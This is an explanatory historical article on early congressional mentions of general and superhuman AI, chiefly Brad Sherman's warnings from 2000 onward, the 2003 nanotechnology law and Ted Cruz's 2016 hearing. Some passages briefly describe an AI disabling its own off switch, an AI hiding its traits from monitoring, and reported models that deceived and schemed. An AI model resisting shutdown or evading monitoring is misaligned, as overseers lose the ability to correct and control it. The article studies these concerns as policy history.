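# Mentions of general or superhuman AI by members of the US Congress before 2023

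## What members could say, where they could say it, and what they had heard about general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks. The United States Congress began to debate it in earnest in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. In the two decades before that, a few senators and representatives had raised the subject on their own in hearings, floor speeches and occasionally the text of a bill. They asked whether machines might one day equal or surpass human intelligence, or escape human control, but little came of it at the time.

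In 2015, members of Congress proposed one federal bill relating to AI of any kind; in 2021 they proposed 134, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023). *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) still described American policymakers as having only recently begun to discuss AGI. That was true of Congress as a whole, but a handful of members had discussed it earlier. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that on the same day OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president thought might already qualify as AGI.

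### Four terms

*Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes AI in general as computerized systems that act "in ways commonly thought to require intelligence". That covers nearly everything members discussed as AI before 2023, most of which was narrow AI.

**Narrow AI** does a specific task. A chess program, the usual example, may beat every human player but be unable to read a letter or book a flight.

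**AGI** would be able to do a wider range of work than narrow AI. For example, one program could learn the work of a law clerk, an accountant and a laboratory researcher, and do each as well as a capable person. No such system existed when these members spoke. People who use the term have never agreed on exactly what counts as AGI. In 2024 four senators who led a bipartisan working group on AI were still asking committees to "better define AGI in consultation with experts".

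**Superintelligence**, or superhuman AI, would far exceed the best human minds in nearly every field. An example would be a single machine that outdid the leading specialists in physics, medicine and military strategy.

People often treat AGI and superintelligence as the same thing. Stuart Russell (2023), a computer scientist who testified to senators in July of that year, described an AGI "possibly exceeding human capabilities in every relevant dimension", which is superintelligence or close to it. Sceptics also merge the two. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar (2023) traced most doomsday scenarios to a single notion, "God-like AI", and used both terms for it.

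**Loss of control** is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or switch off an AI system. For example, a system given a goal might disable its own off switch because it could not reach the goal if switched off. It would not need to hate people or be conscious to do this. The concern is separate from the other two, since a general AI might stay obedient and a weapon with quite limited abilities might become impossible to recall. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, connected the ideas in a statement to the Senate. He said that developers will probably soon be able to build smarter-than-human AI, and that people will lose control of it if developers build it with anything like present technical understanding. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second, so it matters which one a member was asking about.

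*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates the likelihood of a harm from its severity and argues that an unlikely harm can deserve as much worry as a likely one if its consequences are bad enough. Loss of control over AI could lead to human extinction, though opinions on its probability vary widely. A witness who dismisses the subject as far-fetched because AGI is decades away has therefore addressed the timing but not the severity of the harm.

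### From a remark to a law

Most of the early mentions occurred in committee hearings. Members commonly begin a hearing with opening statements, in which they may say what they like within their allotted time, and nobody has to reply. Witnesses then summarise their written testimony and take questions.

The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) explains that House rules guarantee every committee member who wants it five minutes to question each witness. A committee may vote to give some members longer, up to an hour divided equally between the parties. The Senate has no chamber-wide rule, but the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) reports that several committees have set their own limits, and that some hold senators to five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn. Five minutes is very little time to discuss general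 AI, because the first minute may go to agreeing on what the terms mean. A member who uses the time to ask about superintelligence also gives up the chance to ask about the hearing's own topic. Committee staff often draft the questions, and after 1995 they did so without the Office of Technology Assessment, the technical advisory office that Congress had stopped funding.

A member who runs out of time at a hearing can send the witness a question for the record, a written question that the committee prints with the answer. According to the advocacy group Research!America (2026), staff circulate a deadline, often within days of the hearing, and the replies enter the official record, where later lawmakers may cite them. This is useful for an unusual topic because the witness has time to think and the member doesn't have to raise it aloud in front of colleagues, but hardly anyone notices the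 exchange.

House members can speak on any subject, without a hearing or a witness, at times when the chamber has no legislation before it. *Nonlegislative Debate in the House* (Hudiburg 2025) lists one-minute speeches, five-minute "morning-hour" speeches, and "special-order" speeches of 5 to 60 minutes, which usually follow the day's legislative business. A representative with an interest few colleagues share can therefore put a long and careful argument into the record without persuading anyone, since other members don't have to attend.

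Opening statements, questions, written answers and floor speeches create a public record and may embarrass or inform an agency, but no official has to act on them. To require action, a member needs legislative text that becomes law.

Any member may introduce a bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the steps that follow. Leaders refer the bill to a committee, which receives far more bills than it can pursue, and the committee's chair decides which get attention. If the chair takes up a bill, the committee holds a markup, a session at which members offer amendments and vote on them. A single member can add a sentence about AGI to someone else's bill at this stage if a majority agrees. But an amendment adopted at markup changes only what the committee recommends. To become law, the bill must pass both chambers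 in identical form and then go to the president. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The provisions of an enacted law differ in legal force. An instruction to an agency to write a plan binds that agency, while a definition only sets the reach of the law's other provisions. A "sense of Congress" clause records an opinion and has no legal force, even in an enacted statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* explains. The significance of a mention of general AI in a bill therefore depends largely on the kind of provision it appears in.

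AI bills of every kind were also unlikely to pass. Stanford HAI found that 2 per cent of the federal AI bills proposed in 2021 became law, and 10 per cent in 2022, when nine of 88 passed. The failure of any one bill on general AI therefore does not show that Congress had considered the idea and rejected it.

### What members had heard

From 2014 onward, a member who wanted to bring up superhuman AI could quote a famous person. Most of these quotes came from half a dozen public statements.

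The British physicist Stephen Hawking came first, with an essay in the spring of 2014 on the promise and danger of AI. That autumn, The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* reported that the essay had set off arguments about enslavement by robots.

That summer Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Bostrom argues that a machine far more capable than people could gain decisive power over the future, and that its makers would have to work out how to control it before they built it. The book is the only one of these sources that develops the argument at length.

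Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, spoke at a symposium of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's aeronautics department on October 24, 2014. When an audience member asked about AI, Musk called it probably "our biggest existential threat", compared its development to "summoning the demon", and, as Silicon Republic reported, leaned toward some regulatory oversight. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* quoted another line from the same answer, that the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey* would be "like a puppy dog" next to what was possible.

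Hawking returned to the subject in a BBC interview broadcast on December 2, 2014. The interviewer had asked about a new version of the system that Hawking, who had motor neurone disease, used to communicate. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes his reply: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." Rappler reported more of his reasoning, which distinguished narrow from superhuman AI. Hawking found the existing, primitive forms of AI very useful, but feared a later kind that would "take off on its own" and redesign itself.

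The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, then published two open letters in 2015, both signed by Hawking and Musk. The January letter came out of a conference in Puerto Rico and called for research to keep increasingly capable AI systems reliable and beneficial. The July letter, released at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The two are easy to confuse, but the July letter had little to do with general AI because the weapons it described did not need broad intelligence.

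Musk made his other much-quoted remark on July 15, 2017, to state governors, who had no vote in Congress, at a meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs. Musk answered that they would do everything better than people, and added that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilization. The exact words differ between outlets. WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017) has "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", while the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk* (2017) omits "existential" in its text and has a "risk to the existence of human civilization" in its headline. Musk also asked the government to step in quickly and oversee the technology, according to David Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*.

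Senator Ted Cruz used Musk's words at a hearing in November 2016, and Representative Barbara Comstock did so at another in June 2018. Such quotations were appealing because they were short and came from people whom no colleague could call ignorant of technology. They were weak evidence, though, because neither Hawking nor Musk was an AI researcher, and the spoken remarks were answers to somebody else's question, with no argument that a witness could examine. They were also met with some amusement. The Daily Dot wondered whether Musk had been getting into the Halloween spirit, and Sandoval, according to WNCW, was grinning when he asked about the robots. The quotations also cannot explain the earliest case, since Representative Brad Sherman of California began to warn of intelligence above the human level in 2000, fourteen years before any of them.

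### Which cases count, and what the record misses

In each case below, a member of Congress, and not only a witness, raised human-level AI, superhuman AI or loss of control before January 2023. The cases exclude hearings where an expert brought up AGI and no member responded. They also exclude the much larger body of talk about jobs, facial recognition, biased algorithms and competition with China, unless the member connected it to one of the three ideas above. Exchanges about weapons qualify only if the worry was that people might lose the power to direct or stop the weapons.

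Nobody knows how many times members of Congress mentioned general or superhuman AI before 2023. GovInfo's *Congressional Hearings*, the guide to the government's online collection, says that most hearings appear between two months and two years after they take place, and that the collection is incomplete because each committee decides what to release. ProQuest's *Committee Hearings*, a guide from a commercial publisher of the same records, adds that some are never published. Senate committees must now post a transcript or recording of an open meeting within 21 business days, but a recording leaves out written questions and answers submitted afterwards. Printed transcripts are good evidence of what a member said, at least in the House, whose rules require them to be verbatim or nearly so. Because of the gaps, however, the lack of a recorded mention is poor evidence that no member made one.

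Large datasets are of limited help. *C-QUERI* (2025) gathers transcripts of 16,130 hearings, with 1,774 committee members and 69,149 witnesses, and splits them into questions and answers. But it begins with the Congress that sat in 2003, too late to include Sherman's first warnings, and covers only transcripts available in April 2022. *C-QUERI* also reports that the official data sometimes fail to identify the members present.

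The nearest thing to a published count concerns AI in general. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) used figures from Bloomberg Government on legislation, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports:

| Congress | Years | Mentions of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 114th | 2015–16 | 17 |
| 115th | 2017–18 | 149 |
| 116th | 2019–20 | 506 |
| 117th | 2021 only | 295 |

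The rise is real, but most of these mentions are not members speaking. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), in a slightly earlier tally for the 116th Congress, counts 173 pieces of legislation, 70 committee reports and 243 Congressional Research Service reports, so half of the mentions came from Congress's research staff. The breakdown does not include questions asked at hearings.

A count limited to members and general AI would have to look quite different. *What Washington Says About AGI* (2026), an informal survey, used one AI model to research the public statements of every sitting member and another to score them. It found roughly 20 members who took AGI seriously, including Sherman, and 151 for whom it could find no substantial quotation about AI. Its author warns that the scores are noisy, and many of the quotations date from 2023 or later. A similar search of statements from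 before 2023 would also have to cover other terms, such as Sherman's "engineered intelligence", which a search for "artificial general intelligence" would miss.

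## Brad Sherman's warnings about "engineered intelligence", 2000 to 2022

Brad Sherman, a Democrat who has represented part of Los Angeles in the House since 1997, began warning colleagues about machines smarter than people in 2000, sixteen years before the Ted Cruz hearing that is the usual starting date for this history. He has given roughly the same speech ever since. Most of his proposals were not adopted, but in 2003 he helped put a reference to superhuman AI into a federal law, and that reference was still in the law when ChatGPT appeared.

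### Two speeches in 2000

On the evening of May 17, 2000, Sherman spoke on the House floor about trade with China and the World Bank. With a few minutes left, he turned to a third topic, which he admitted had him "stumped". His staff had advised against raising it, warning that he would be the only one talking about it and that "you will look weird" (Congressional Record, 2000).

Sherman argued that nuclear proliferation, environmental catastrophe and overpopulation were already getting attention as dangers to the whole species. He wanted to add a fourth, which had no name, so he called it engineered intelligence. Genetic engineers might alter animal or human DNA to create a creature smarter than anyone who has ever lived, which he thought could be 20, 30 or 50 years away. Or computer engineers might get there first, using silicon chips to build machines that might not accept people as their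 "peers or masters". Nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, might blur the line between the two. A friend had told him that humanity's last decision could be whether its successors were carbon-based or silicon-based, and Sherman was still repeating this in 2023.

Sherman wanted Congress to start early, with a national commission, because he expected the ethics of a new intelligent species to take longer to settle than the science would take to arrive. His example was nuclear weapons. Einstein warned President Roosevelt about them only a few years before they existed, so governments had to work out the rules afterwards. Sherman did not claim that an engineered intelligence would be hostile, or ask Congress to stop anyone from building one. He ended by inviting colleagues to dinner to discuss the bill. No other member replied to the speech before the presiding officer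 declared a recess.

Sherman tried again on June 6. The Congressional Record (2000) for that night quotes him on "remembered intelligence", which looks like a stenographer's mishearing of "engineered intelligence". He said it would perhaps not arrive in the lifetime of members who had lost their hair, but certainly would in that of some of the younger people at the back of the room. He wondered whether the law should limit the creation of computers that could ask if they were alive, and cited *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that he admitted he had not read. The commission was now delayed until "probably next Congress". He said that Washington creates a commission when it does not know what to do, and that it also tends to wait until the last minute. His speeches of 2007, 2019 and 2023 on the same theme do not mention the commission.

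### The nanotechnology hearing of April 2003

Sherman got some answers on April 9, 2003, when the House Science Committee, on which he sat, heard from four witnesses. According to the charter in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the committee met to consider H.R. 766, a bill to set up a national programme of nanotechnology research, in light of the technology's effects on society. The bill suited Sherman because he counted both genetic engineering ("wet") and computer engineering ("dry") as nanotechnology, and because both parties supported the bill, so anything attached to it had a fair chance of becoming law.

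Kurzweil, one of the witnesses, argued in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) that people expect too little of the future because they assume change will continue at its present pace. By his measurements, the capability of information technologies for a given price generally doubles every year. If that continued for 26 years, a dollar would buy about 67 million times as much computation. He expected computers to exceed the brain's computational capacity within a couple of decades, at about the same time as researchers finished working out the brain's design.

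Kurzweil opposed any broad attempt to give up the research because he thought that would only drive it underground. But he wanted people to study the consequences. The Human Genome Project had spent 3 to 5 per cent of its budgets on ethical, legal and social questions, and he called a similar commitment for nanotechnology "appropriate and constructive".

Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican who chaired the subcommittee on space, was suspicious of the whole enterprise. In the transcript published by the House, he called himself the skunk at the lawn party and asked whether the witnesses wanted to put sociology and literature majors in charge of the engineers. He expected bureaucracy to slow the science. He also asked, "Are we assuming the nuts aren't going to be the ones on the panel?", because he thought official panels would give a forum to the kind of activists who had turned Europe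 against genetically modified crops.

Vicki Colvin, who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, partly agreed with him. She wanted social scientists to study how a technology would change people's lives, but thought nanotechnologists should decide which technologies were realistic. Kurzweil favoured public debate but shared Rohrabacher's worry about regulation. Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, proposed panels of ordinary citizens. Colvin's division of labour is sensible for most products but works less well for superhuman intelligence, because the people best placed to judge whether it is realistic may also risk losing funding if they answer frankly.

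Sherman, who spoke next, complained that he had hours of material and only five minutes, so he promised written questions and offered to buy the witnesses lunch. He told Rohrabacher that poets had made people want to go into space long before any subcommittee authorised the trip. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, was briefing members on the Iraq war elsewhere in the building. Sherman described that war as an effort to keep the wrong people from doing the wrong kinds of science, and said that anyone who thought only fools wanted to control science should talk to the soldiers.

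Sherman spent the rest of his time on intelligence itself, which he called the most explosive thing in the universe because it had produced nuclear fusion. With no time left, he asked each witness how many years it would take for any branch of nanotechnology to produce an intelligence beyond that of any known human. He added that they should pick a number large enough that no one could hold them to it, "because we will forget your answer in less than a decade".

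| Witness | Background | Answer | Year implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and author | 26 years | 2029 |
| Vicki Colvin | Director of a nanotechnology centre | 45 years | 2048 |
| Langdon Winner | Political scientist | "I hope never" | None |
| Christine Peterson | President of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit | 25 to 30 years | 2028 to 2033 |

Winner thought the public would be profoundly distressed to learn that researchers were working toward a successor species, and asked why taxpayers should pay for one. Kurzweil answered that some patients with Parkinson's disease or deafness already had computers in their brains, so the outcome would be an enhanced human species, not a replacement for it. Peterson was surprised that the question had come up. She told the committee that people often called her work science fiction, but that a picture of the world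 30 years ahead that does not sound like science fiction is definitely wrong. Sherman repeated this remark in his speeches of 2007, 2019 and 2023.

He also overstated what the four answers showed. In 2007, and again in 2019, he reported a consensus among the experts that a computer would pass the Turing test and exceed human intelligence in roughly 25 years. (A computer passes the Turing test if a person exchanging text messages with it cannot tell that it is a computer.) There was no such consensus in the spoken answers. Two witnesses gave figures close to 25 years, one gave 45 and one refused to give a number. Sherman's question had covered genetic engineering as well as computers, and nobody in the exchange mentioned the Turing test. He had also encouraged the witnesses to err on the long side, so it is hard to know whether they gave their best guesses or upper limits. A fair summary is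 that two futurists expected superhuman intelligence of some kind by about 2030.

### The markup and the law

The House Science Committee met to amend the bill on May 1. Sherman offered four amendments, two of them jointly with Chris Bell, a Democrat from Texas. The committee's report, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), records what happened to each amendment, and comparing them with the final law shows which survived.

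| Amendment | At the markup | In the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics research to include the possible development of non-human intelligence | Adopted | Yes, reworded |
| A study of standards for safe nanotechnology | Adopted | Yes, reworded |
| Annual figures on spending for social and ethical research (with Bell) | Adopted | Yes |
| At least 5 per cent of all funds for social and ethical research (with Bell) | Defeated | No |

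Sherman got everything he asked for except the 5 per cent share of funding. The bill authorised about $2.36 billion over three years, so 5 per cent would have been roughly $118 million. That sum would have covered all the social and ethical effects of nanotechnology, and machine intelligence might have received very little of it.

The committee compared the planned ethics research with the Human Genome Project's, so it accepted the precedent but objected to the percentage. *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (Semiconductor Digest, 2003) describes a spirited argument over whether Congress should set an amount at all. The question was reasonable, since agencies must spend a fixed share whether or not they have good proposals to fund. Sherman argued that nanotechnology was "every bit as explosive as nuclear technology" and that the social research should come before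 the new possibilities did. The committee decided by voice vote, so there is no record of how each member voted.

The committee was more receptive to Sherman's ideas than to his budget. Three years after his staff had warned him that he would look weird, the committee, then under Republican control, said in the views section of its report that it wanted the research to cover technologies "which may create entities with intelligence surpassing that of the average human today". Such language does not bind an agency as a statute does, but it put in writing the committee's view that superhuman intelligence deserved study.

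When the full House debated the bill on May 7, most speakers praised nanotechnology's economic promise, and many praised a local university. Ralph Hall of Texas, the committee's senior Democrat, thought some of the concerns belonged "more in the realm of science fiction" and put more weight on health and the environment. The Congressional Record (2003) shows that Sherman, by his own account, used part of his five minutes to stall until the chairman's speakers arrived. He also told members that a new level of intelligence might protect people, compete with them or keep them as pets. He conceded that the problem would not arrive that decade, but said that working out what to do about it would take longer than a decade.

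Bell then tried to amend the bill to add toxicological studies to the concerns that researchers must address. Sherwood Boehlert of New York, the committee's chairman, objected that this "overspecifies the issues". The same paragraph of the bill already specified non-human intelligence. Hall read those words aloud in support of Bell's amendment, and no one objected to them.

Sherman said during this debate that he had just spent two days at a Foresight Institute conference in Palo Alto, where he met people from the Singularity Institute, who worked on the implications of AI. The Singularity Institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

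Congress passed a final version in November, as Carlson (2003) reported in *Congress Greenlights Nanotechnology R&D Measure*. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* requires the national programme to ensure that researchers consider ethical, legal, environmental and other concerns as they develop the technology. These concerns include the use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

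The committee report credits Sherman with the House version of that clause. His phrase, "non-human intelligence", could also describe animal intelligence, whereas the law refers plainly to superhuman AI. The law's wording does not appear in the House committee's text, so it was added later, either in the Senate or while the two chambers were agreeing on a common version.

The clause is part of a legally binding but weak instruction to the executive branch. It requires the programme to fund research on social concerns, have its research centres work on them too, combine that work with the technical research where possible, and hold public discussions. An agency could do all of this without spending anything on AI, because superhuman AI is only one example in a list. Sherman and Bell's reporting requirement would not reveal this, since it covers only the total for all social and ethical work.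 The clause also applies to AI only where nanotechnology helps to build it. Kurzweil had testified that ordinary computer chips already met some definitions of nanotechnology, which would bring in nearly all AI, but the law does not settle whether such chips count.

Congress gave a second task to the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. As part of its first review of the programme, the council was to study whether nanotechnology needed standards, guidelines or strategies for responsible development. The law lists six subjects for that study, including self-replicating machines, encryption, the enhancement of human intelligence, and AI. The review came out in 2006. Sherman had good reason to notice a useful result, yet his speeches of 2007, 2019 and 2023 mention neither the study nor the clause. In 2007 he cited the hearing in a footnote but did not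 mention the law that resulted from it.

### The argument of the 2007 speech

Sherman explained his reasoning most fully in a December 2007 keynote speech to a healthcare technology conference. His office published the speech as *Engineered Intelligence* (2007), and he updated the text in October 2013.

Sherman started from the supposed consensus on 25 years and gave a reason to expect progress to continue after that. Engineers, he argued, will use intelligent computers to design more intelligent computers, which will help to design still better ones. He called this a positive feedback loop, and did not know whether it would produce the murderous Hal of *2001* or the earnest android Data of *Star Trek*. He then addressed the objection that a malevolent computer would be harmless because it is only a box and cannot act on the world. He answered that somebody would lend it a pair of hands in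 return for a good stock tip. Sherman was joking, but his point is sound, because a machine that can offer people something they want does not need its own body to act on the world.

Sherman took reassurance from a distinction between intelligence and what he called ambition. He defined ambition as an instinct to survive, a desire to change the world to ensure survival, and usually a desire to multiply. A machine might be brilliant and have none of these. His washing machine did not seem to care whether he turned it off, but his pet mouse did. The distinction was not new to him. *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (The Hill, 2003) quoted his test for a self-aware and ambitious computer, which was whether it demanded the minimum wage.

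Sherman also applied this distinction in a request to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which paid for advanced work on supercomputers. He said in the speech that he had urged the agency to develop systems that were as useful as possible but avoided self-awareness, "or at least ambition", but he did not mention a reply.

Genetic engineers worried Sherman more in this respect, because they start with material that already has ambition. Microbes that did not try to survive and replicate left no descendants, so everything alive today comes from ancestors that did. An engineer who began with human DNA might produce a 2,000-pound mammal with a 300-pound brain that could beat anyone's grandchildren on the law school admission test, and it would presumably want to live. Sherman had once pictured the two professions competing to create humanity's successor. By the time of this text, he thought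 a mixture was more likely, with people using drugs, altered genes and implanted chips first to cure disease and then to become more capable. This is close to what Kurzweil had told him in 2003.

Sherman warned that the last time a higher intelligence appeared on the planet, which he dated to about 50,000 years ago, our ancestors met the Neanderthals, and "it did not work out so well for the Neanderthals."

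Finally, he returned to Einstein's letter. Nuclear technology had arrived as a bomb and found peaceful uses later, but he expected engineered intelligence to bring its benefits first and its dangers gradually. Society would therefore have far more than six years to prepare, "unless we choose to squander the next few decades". He thought that with enough planning, people could have useful supercomputers without creating a new level of intelligence, and could then pause to decide whether they wanted one.

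The weak point in Sherman's argument is his account of ambition. He treated the wish to survive as a separate trait that evolution gave to mice and engineers could leave out of computers. But a system with no survival instinct may still disable its off switch to reach its goal, as in the earlier example of loss of control. The washing machine is poor evidence against this, since it has no information about its off switch. If the objection is right, an agency that checked its computers only for consciousness and a love of life could miss the dangerous ones. Sherman's request to DARPA would also be much harder to carry out, because a useful machine generally needs a goal.

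The Neanderthal comparison has a related difficulty, because Neanderthals and modern humans were both products of natural selection and both had the ambition that Sherman thought computers might lack. By his own reasoning, the story fits an engineered animal better than an engineered computer. Sherman himself pointed out in 2023 that humans, unlike the Neanderthals, have the advantage of designing their rivals. The comparison does support the more modest claim that the less intelligent party should not count on setting the terms.

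None of this makes the speech foolish. In 2007, seven years before Bostrom's book, few people in public life had considered the feedback loop, the problem of the box and the gap between intelligence and motive, let alone put all three into a talk for healthcare executives.

### Later hearings and the 2019 statement

The subject also came up the same year in a nanotechnology report from the Joint Economic Committee, which has members from both chambers of Congress. The report discussed the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which technology, usually through machines that improve themselves, begins to change too fast for people to foresee the results.

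By 2008 Sherman chaired the House subcommittee on terrorism, nonproliferation and trade, and he chose the biological half of his theme as the subject of a hearing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008) is the record of that hearing, held on June 19. Its full title includes the question of whether the world would see sensible international regulation or a new kind of arms race. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, Sherman opened by asking when, if ever, it should be permissible to use genetic technology to enhance people and not just to treat them. The group's account lists superintelligence, supercomputers, supersoldiers and superanimals among the possible results of genetic research. The appendix reprints Sherman's speech of May 17, 2000, including the passage on silicon chips, which thus entered the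 official record a second time.

On May 17, 2019, exactly 19 years after that first speech, Sherman submitted a statement to the House Science Committee. *Engineered Intelligence* (2019) is a lightly edited version of his 2007 speech. He had said in 2007 that bio-engineers "should" be able to build a mammal with an enormous brain, and he changed this to "may". He kept the references to DARPA and the Neanderthals.

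Sherman's 2019 statement also repeated the consensus on 25 years, which had become awkward by then. Counted from the 2003 hearing, 25 years ends in 2028, which was only nine years away. Yet he still offered the reassurance that there were "far more than six years" to prepare, and still warned against squandering "the next few decades". If Sherman believed the forecast, most of the time had already passed. He left both passages in place, which suggests that he was repeating the number as part of the speech and no longer keeping track of it as an estimate. There is no sign that anyone on the committee asked him about it.

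### After ChatGPT

On April 28, 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Sherman spoke again on the House floor, in a speech titled *Issues of the Day* (2023) in the Congressional Record. Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others had called for a six-month pause in AI research. Sherman predicted that no pause would happen and thought it would achieve little anyway, because Congress had "squandered at least 23 years". He also commended Speaker Kevin McCarthy, which he noted he did not often do, for bringing the House together two days earlier to hear about AI from two professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

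Oddly, ChatGPT's release made Sherman more relaxed about timing. He accepted that it had passed the Turing test, but thought it had cheated by imitating what people had written on the internet, like a parrot. He thought real machine intelligence was probably decades away and that the serious trouble would come in the second half of the century, although the consensus he had been citing since 2007 implied that it would arrive in five years.

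Sherman proposed that 10 per cent of all the money "we spend on AI research" go to preventing self-awareness, volition and ambition in AI systems and to monitoring for them. He did not say whether "we" meant the government or the whole country, which would be very different sums. The share was double what he and Bell had sought in 2003, and for a much narrower purpose. He added that researchers should perhaps also check whether an AI system knows about the monitoring. A system that knew could hide those traits.

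Sherman still relied on his earlier distinction between intelligence and ambition. He argued that if you told the largest computer you planned to unplug it and sell it for parts, it would help you work out the price, whereas a cockroach would resist a similar threat. He thought AI was ahead in the race to produce a successor species, but that genetic engineers had the raw material with a will to live. He said he was "rooting for team human, which may not even be in the race".

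Sherman's current bill is described in his office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*. The bill would authorise federal research grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, to develop ways of detecting and preventing self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems. Sherman developed it in consultation with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose people he had met in Palo Alto in 2003.

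The case for the bill replaces the older speeches' timeline, the second half of the century, with forecasts from OpenAI's Sam Altman and others that AI will surpass human intelligence within a few years. The bill would also have researchers look for systems that set their own goals in any other way. Part of the justification is reports of AI models that deceived, cheated and plotted murder in pursuit of a single goal. This comes much closer to the objection that a machine needs only a goal, and no instinct for survival, to become dangerous. Sherman's office now asks for only "a few million" dollars to start with, rather than a tenth of AI research spending, and it reports no vote on the bill.

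## Ted Cruz's questions at the Senate hearing of November 2016

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, raised the subject on November 30, 2016, at a hearing on "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" held by the Senate subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness, which he chaired. Experts told him that no robot uprising was imminent, but that people should start working on the dangers early. Cruz does not seem to have pursued their advice about starting early. Since he became chairman of the full Commerce Committee in 2025, he has talked about AI mostly as a race with China.

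Cruz said at the hearing that it was the first congressional hearing on AI. His office made the narrower claim, in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, that it was the first to focus "solely" on the subject. Brad Sherman had already asked four witnesses about superhuman intelligence at a House hearing in 2003, and a clause on AI "which exceeds human capacity" had been federal law for almost 13 years.

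Four witnesses testified. Eric Horvitz ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond and was interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI, which technology companies had just formed to discuss the ethics of their work. Andrew Moore was dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and a former vice president of Google. Greg Brockman was co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than a year old. Steve Chien worked on autonomous spacecraft at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

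### The question about Skynet

Cruz's opening statement was mainly about the economy and national power. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, Henry Ford's assembly line and the invention of flight, and cited a forecast by the consulting firm Accenture that AI could double annual economic growth by 2035. He warned that the United States might lose its lead to China or Russia. He closed by saying that AI raised "opportunities and potential threats at the same time". The threats he had named were to privacy, national security and America's position.

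The threat from AI itself came up when he questioned the witnesses. Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, quotes him as asking "How concerned should we be about the general prospects of AI". He then put the question another way, with a nod to the *Terminator* films: "does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" Skynet is the films' military computer network, which turns on humanity when its operators try to shut it down. Cruz also asked whether Elon Musk was right to fear that AI developers were "summoning the demon", the phrase from Musk's 2014 talk, according to CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*. (CRA is the Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and laboratories.)

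The Senate Commerce Committee's printed transcript, *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), quotes Cruz as saying "the general prospects of AI". The transcript is the authority on his exact words, but transcribers sometimes mishear, and he may well have said "the prospects of general AI". The printed phrase is odd, and at least two witnesses answered him about general AI.

Cruz asked several distinct questions, and they were better than the Skynet joke made them sound. The question of when Skynet goes online is about timing. How concerned people should be, and whether Musk was right, also depend on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. A witness could answer the timing question accurately and leave the others open, which is more or less what happened.

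Cruz asked about Musk in front of Greg Brockman, who worked for Musk at OpenAI. Musk was then the organization's co-chair, as Brockman told the subcommittee in his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*. None of the reports on the hearing mentions this connection or any attempt to find out what Musk had meant.

### What the witnesses denied and what they granted

Horvitz answered that there was a lot of hyperbole about AI, especially from Hollywood, and that current technology came nowhere near Skynet's abilities. But he thought it would help to start work on some basic questions right away. Route Fifty gives the example of how to stop systems from updating themselves or changing their own programming, which is a question about loss of control. He also told the senators that it is useful to stretch one's idea of what could go wrong in order to prevent it.

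Gizmodo's preview of the hearing, *Ted Cruz, Notable Human Man, Launches Investigation Into Artificial Intelligence*, quotes what Horvitz told the BBC in 2015 about the long-term prospect of losing control of some kinds of AI: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." That remark was about whether it would ever happen. In the reports of the hearing, he made only the much weaker claim that it was not about to happen.

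Moore compared existing AI systems to "idiot savants". The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* reports his explanation that they could search very well, but only in "the space we prescribe". This was a fair description of AI in 2016. A program that played Go at a superhuman level could do nothing else, because its makers had given it nothing else to search. But Cruz had asked about the future, and Moore's remark would be reassuring about that only if AI systems kept this limitation. Moore's own written testimony gave a reason to think they might not.

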